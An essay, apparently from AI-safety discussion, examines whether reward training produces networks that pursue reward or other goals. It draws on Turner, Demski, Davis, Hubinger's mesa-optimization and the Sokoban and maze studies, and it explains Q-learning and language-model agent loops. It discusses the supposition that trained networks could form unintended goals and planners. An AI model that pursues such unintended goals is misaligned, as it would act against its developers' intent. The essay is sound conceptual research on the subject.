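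Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for getting reward, in response to the objection that it selects for networks that get a lot of reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms find the policy with the most reward, but these theorems assume very thorough exploration, and a robot that tried every possible action in the real world would soon destroy itself.

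Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a learned model of the environment, and did not analyze how starting from a language model would change it. This gap is important because a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about AI systems and rewards before it receives any reward. Some of its computations may already concern reward, and training with rewards could then strengthen them.

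Demski calls Davis's and Turner's shared point the type-error objection. He is sympathetic to it but thinks they overstate it. Training methods calculate a loss from the reward, and a perfectly trained network would be optimal for that loss on the training distribution.

A blog post on Astral Codex Ten, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, supports the distinction between a training objective and what the training produces. It compares language models with the brain, which also learns by predicting what it will sense next. The best way to predict what happens after a tiger appears is to know about tigers, so learning to predict produces a model of the world. Nobody would conclude from how the brain learns that people care only about predicting their sensations.

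The loss argument is therefore right that a trained network need not contain or pursue its loss, and Yudkowsky accepts this too. Davis also objects that asking what else the network pursues presupposes an inner agent. This objection is fair for a fitted line, but weaker for the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied, because they changed where the agent went by editing a single number inside the network.

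### Agents that people build on purpose

Besides AlphaGo, Davis describes another agent that people deliberately built with networks as components, a 2013 program by Mnih and colleagues that learned to play Atari games. The program used an older method called Q-learning, which keeps a table with a row for each state of the game and estimates of how much each action will raise the score, now and later. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries a random one, and corrects the table when the results differ from the estimates.

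A table doesn't work for a game such as Pong if the game's state consists of six continuous numbers, for the positions of the two paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. The same state almost never occurs twice, so the program could almost never use what it had learned. Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network, which gives similar estimates for similar states. The agent is the whole program, and the network only estimates scores.

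Davis's forecast has held up well. In 2026 developers routinely build agents by running a language model in a loop, where a program carries out the actions specified in the model's output and feeds back the results. Other designs give the agent a learned model of its surroundings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes growing interest in agents, including robots, that learn how the world works and use this knowledge to guide their actions. These models need to capture only the features of the world that matter for their purpose.

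But deliberately building an agent doesn't mean choosing its goal. In AlphaGo, the rules of Go define a win. In an agent built around a language model, the loop is simple and the network proposes what to do next. The network's instructions may include a goal, but its training determines how it interprets and follows them. The same system can therefore be both a deliberate agent and an unintended one. The researchers who trained the Sokoban agents meant to build agents, but training produced a planner that nobody wrote.

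Hubinger and colleagues mention an intermediate case called TreeQN, a network that estimates the value of actions in a game. It plans using a tree search that its designers built in. Hubinger and colleagues add that a sufficiently expressive network without a built-in search could learn a similar algorithm.

Davis thinks careful designers could use networks to approximate processes that people already trust, and could avoid building systems that search harder than their representation of value can support. But he does not claim that deliberately built agents are safe, and he accepts that in a competitive world, less careful designs that search harder might win.

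One commenter on his post suggested that people may misunderstand each other because they mean different parts of a system. Some mean the code that runs the network once, and others include its training, the software that connects it to tools, or the finished product and its users. Piecewise linearity can at most describe a single run of the network. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that a loop around a piecewise linear function can run any program, so even if a single run could not contain a planner, the whole agent still could.
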